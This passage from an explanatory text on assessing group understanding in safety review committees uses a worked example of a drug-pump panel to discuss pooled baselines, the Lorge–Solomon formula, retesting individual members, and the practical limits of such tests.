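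Stahl points out that a group could pass as a single thinking person by letting one member speak for it. This is a reason to record a safety committee's discussion as well as its answers. From the written answers alone, a tester could not tell whether three people had worked them out or the engineer had supplied them all. A transcript would show who contributed each fact and whether anyone combined them.

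### The pooled baseline

Suppose a tester gives the pump panel 20 questions. Working alone, the engineer answers 11 correctly, the nurse 9 and the pharmacologist 8. Before seeing their marks, they discuss the questions and answer 17 correctly as a group.

The panel got 17 questions right and the engineer alone got 11, but the panel could have gained four of those six extra answers without working out anything new. The three members did not all get the same questions right, and on 15 questions at least one of them had the right answer when working alone. That 15 is the pooled baseline, the score the panel would reach if it adopted the right answer whenever any member already had it.

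| Before the discussion | Questions | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one member had the answer | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| No member had the answer | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 3 |

The panel answered two more questions correctly than its baseline because it gained three answers and lost one. Only the three gains, which no reviewer had beforehand, suggest that the panel did more than combine what its members already knew. In the lost case, one reviewer had the right answer, but the panel rejected it after discussion. If that question was about a hazard, the panel would have missed a danger that it had the knowledge to catch.

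Guessing inflates the baseline on true-or-false questions. If three people guess at one, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. Three people who knew nothing would therefore have an expected baseline of 17.5 out of 20, and discussion could not improve on it by much. Questions that require a short explanation avoid most of this problem.

The baseline is also demanding, because it assumes that a group always recognises a right answer. Litvak's best AI system caught 71 of his 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. To find all 93, a reader would have had to sort through more than 3,600 comments on ten papers, including repeated comments and an unknown number of wrong ones. A committee that falls slightly short of its baseline may still have done well.

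### Lorge and Solomon's formula

Sometimes a tester knows only how well people do on average, and not which questions each person got right. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon proposed a formula in 1955 that estimates the baseline from this average. It has the same form as the chance that at least one member mentions a fact in discussion. If each of *n* members has probability *p* of answering correctly, the chance that at least one succeeds is

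1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The three reviewers gave 28 right answers in 60 attempts, so *p* is about 0.47. The formula gives 1 − 0.53³, or about 0.85, which is 17 questions out of 20. The panel also happened to score 17, so a tester who relied on the formula would conclude that the discussion added nothing beyond pooling. Counting directly gives a baseline of 15 and three new answers.

The two baselines differ because the formula depends on assumptions that rarely hold:

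- Every member has the same chance of answering every question.
- Members succeed or fail independently, so one person's failure makes another's no more likely.
- The group adopts the right answer whenever any member has it.

In practice, several members get the easy questions right and all of them miss the hard ones, so their right answers overlap more than the formula assumes. Litvak's results are an extreme example. If the 11 systems he lists had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed a given error about 1 time in 6,500. Together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but all 11 missed seven of them.

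A mixed committee can depart from the formula in the other direction. If each specialist mainly answered the questions in their own field, their right answers would overlap little, and the three scores of 11, 9 and 8 could cover all 20 questions. The direct count is therefore the better baseline whenever the tester has each member's answers.

### Testing the members again

The panel might have found the three new answers without combining its members' knowledge. It had a second attempt at each question and more time to think, and it could also have been lucky. If each question had four options and the panel guessed on all five questions that no member had answered correctly, it would get three or more right about 10% of the time. One precaution is to let the members try again alone before they talk, and to count only the questions they all miss twice.

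After the discussion, the tester questions the members alone once more, to find out where the new understanding is. This works only if the questions change slightly, because otherwise people can repeat the answer they heard. Suppose one of the three new answers was to this question:

> The pharmacy doubles the strength of the drug, and the ward installs a second alarm at the nurses' station. Is the pump safe at night?

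The pharmacologist explained that the five-minute limit shrinks in proportion as the strength rises, so doubling the strength cuts it to two and a half minutes. The nurse said the new alarm would bring help within two minutes, so the panel answered yes, help would arrive in time. In the retest, the tester triples the strength instead. The limit is then 100 seconds and help could arrive too late, so the right answer is no, and a reviewer who only remembers the earlier answer will get it wrong.

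The tester then gives the whole panel another version. The possible results are as follows.

| Result of the retest | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Each member can now answer alone | Understanding has passed to the individuals | They looked it up, or would have worked it out on a further attempt |
| One member can answer alone | The panel depends on that person | The others had less time or were tired |
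| No member can answer alone, but the panel can | A candidate for group understanding | Members had forgotten facts and reminded each other, or needed the panel's notes |
| Neither the members nor the panel can answer | The first success was luck or did not last | The new version was harder |

The tester can rule out some of these explanations by giving individuals the same time as the panel and a copy of its notes. If the nurse succeeds once she has the notes, she can use the pharmacologist's reasoning and was only missing a number. If the panel can answer a question about an unfamiliar drug but she still can't, the ability seems to depend on the reviewers working together.

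Stahl, in *Group cognition*, would expect some abilities to follow this pattern. He argues that a group's ability to think depends on its members' interactions, so part of it disappears when the group breaks up. Members might keep some of the ability without showing it in tests they take alone. The test can show where the ability lies, but not whether it counts as group understanding. Delarivière could accept this pattern as good evidence that the group understands, while Khalifa and Goldberg could still insist that a member must understand.

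### Practical limits

A regulator may have only one committee for a given kind of system, whereas Cohen and colleagues had 39 groups. If that committee answers 17 of 20 questions correctly, its score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%, even if the questions are a fair sample of what it needs to understand. A test of this size can reveal a serious problem, such as a committee that fails every question about night shifts, but it can't show that one committee understands slightly better than another or that a new report format has helped.

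Researchers would need many groups to compare formats. Graydon proposes an experiment that measures how fast and how well people read different versions of the same safety argument, with readers from all the backgrounds expected in practice. His experiment would test individual readers, but researchers could instead assign whole panels to each version.

Test questions also become less useful when they are reused, because members who know what to expect can prepare model answers. A company could also coach its staff to explain an argument they could not apply. Changing the numbers in the questions helps for a while, but a committee that takes the test every year will learn its pattern. Unexpected what-if questions from an outside specialist are harder to rehearse, but they make it harder to compare scores from one year to the next.

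Experienced reviewers may resent being tested, particularly if a low score could cost them their place. They might then hide the confusion that the test is meant to find. Presenting it as a test of the report would probably help. If all three reviewers misread the same sentence, the makers should rewrite it. The tester could give the chair only the panel's combined results and discuss individual answers privately with each reviewer.

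The people who wrote the report should not run the test. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends randomised trials and feedback sessions to test whether decision-makers understand the visual summaries of a safety case, with the creators kept out of the feedback sessions. It also describes a less intrusive option, the "sentencing statement", which is an evaluator's written declaration that they understand the system, have explored doubts and have identified what evidence could disprove the case. The declaration alone is no better than answering yes to "Did you understand?", but a committee could require each signatory to name that evidence. On the pump panel, the nurse might write "a log showing that night alarms go unanswered for more than five minutes".

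The studies behind these methods tested patients, journal reviewers, schoolchildren and AI systems. None of them gave a real safety committee individual tests, a group test and a retest, and it is uncertain whether anyone has. The Japanese space agency's experiment with errors planted in a hazard report came closer than most, but the researchers did not test whether staff could find more errors by working together.
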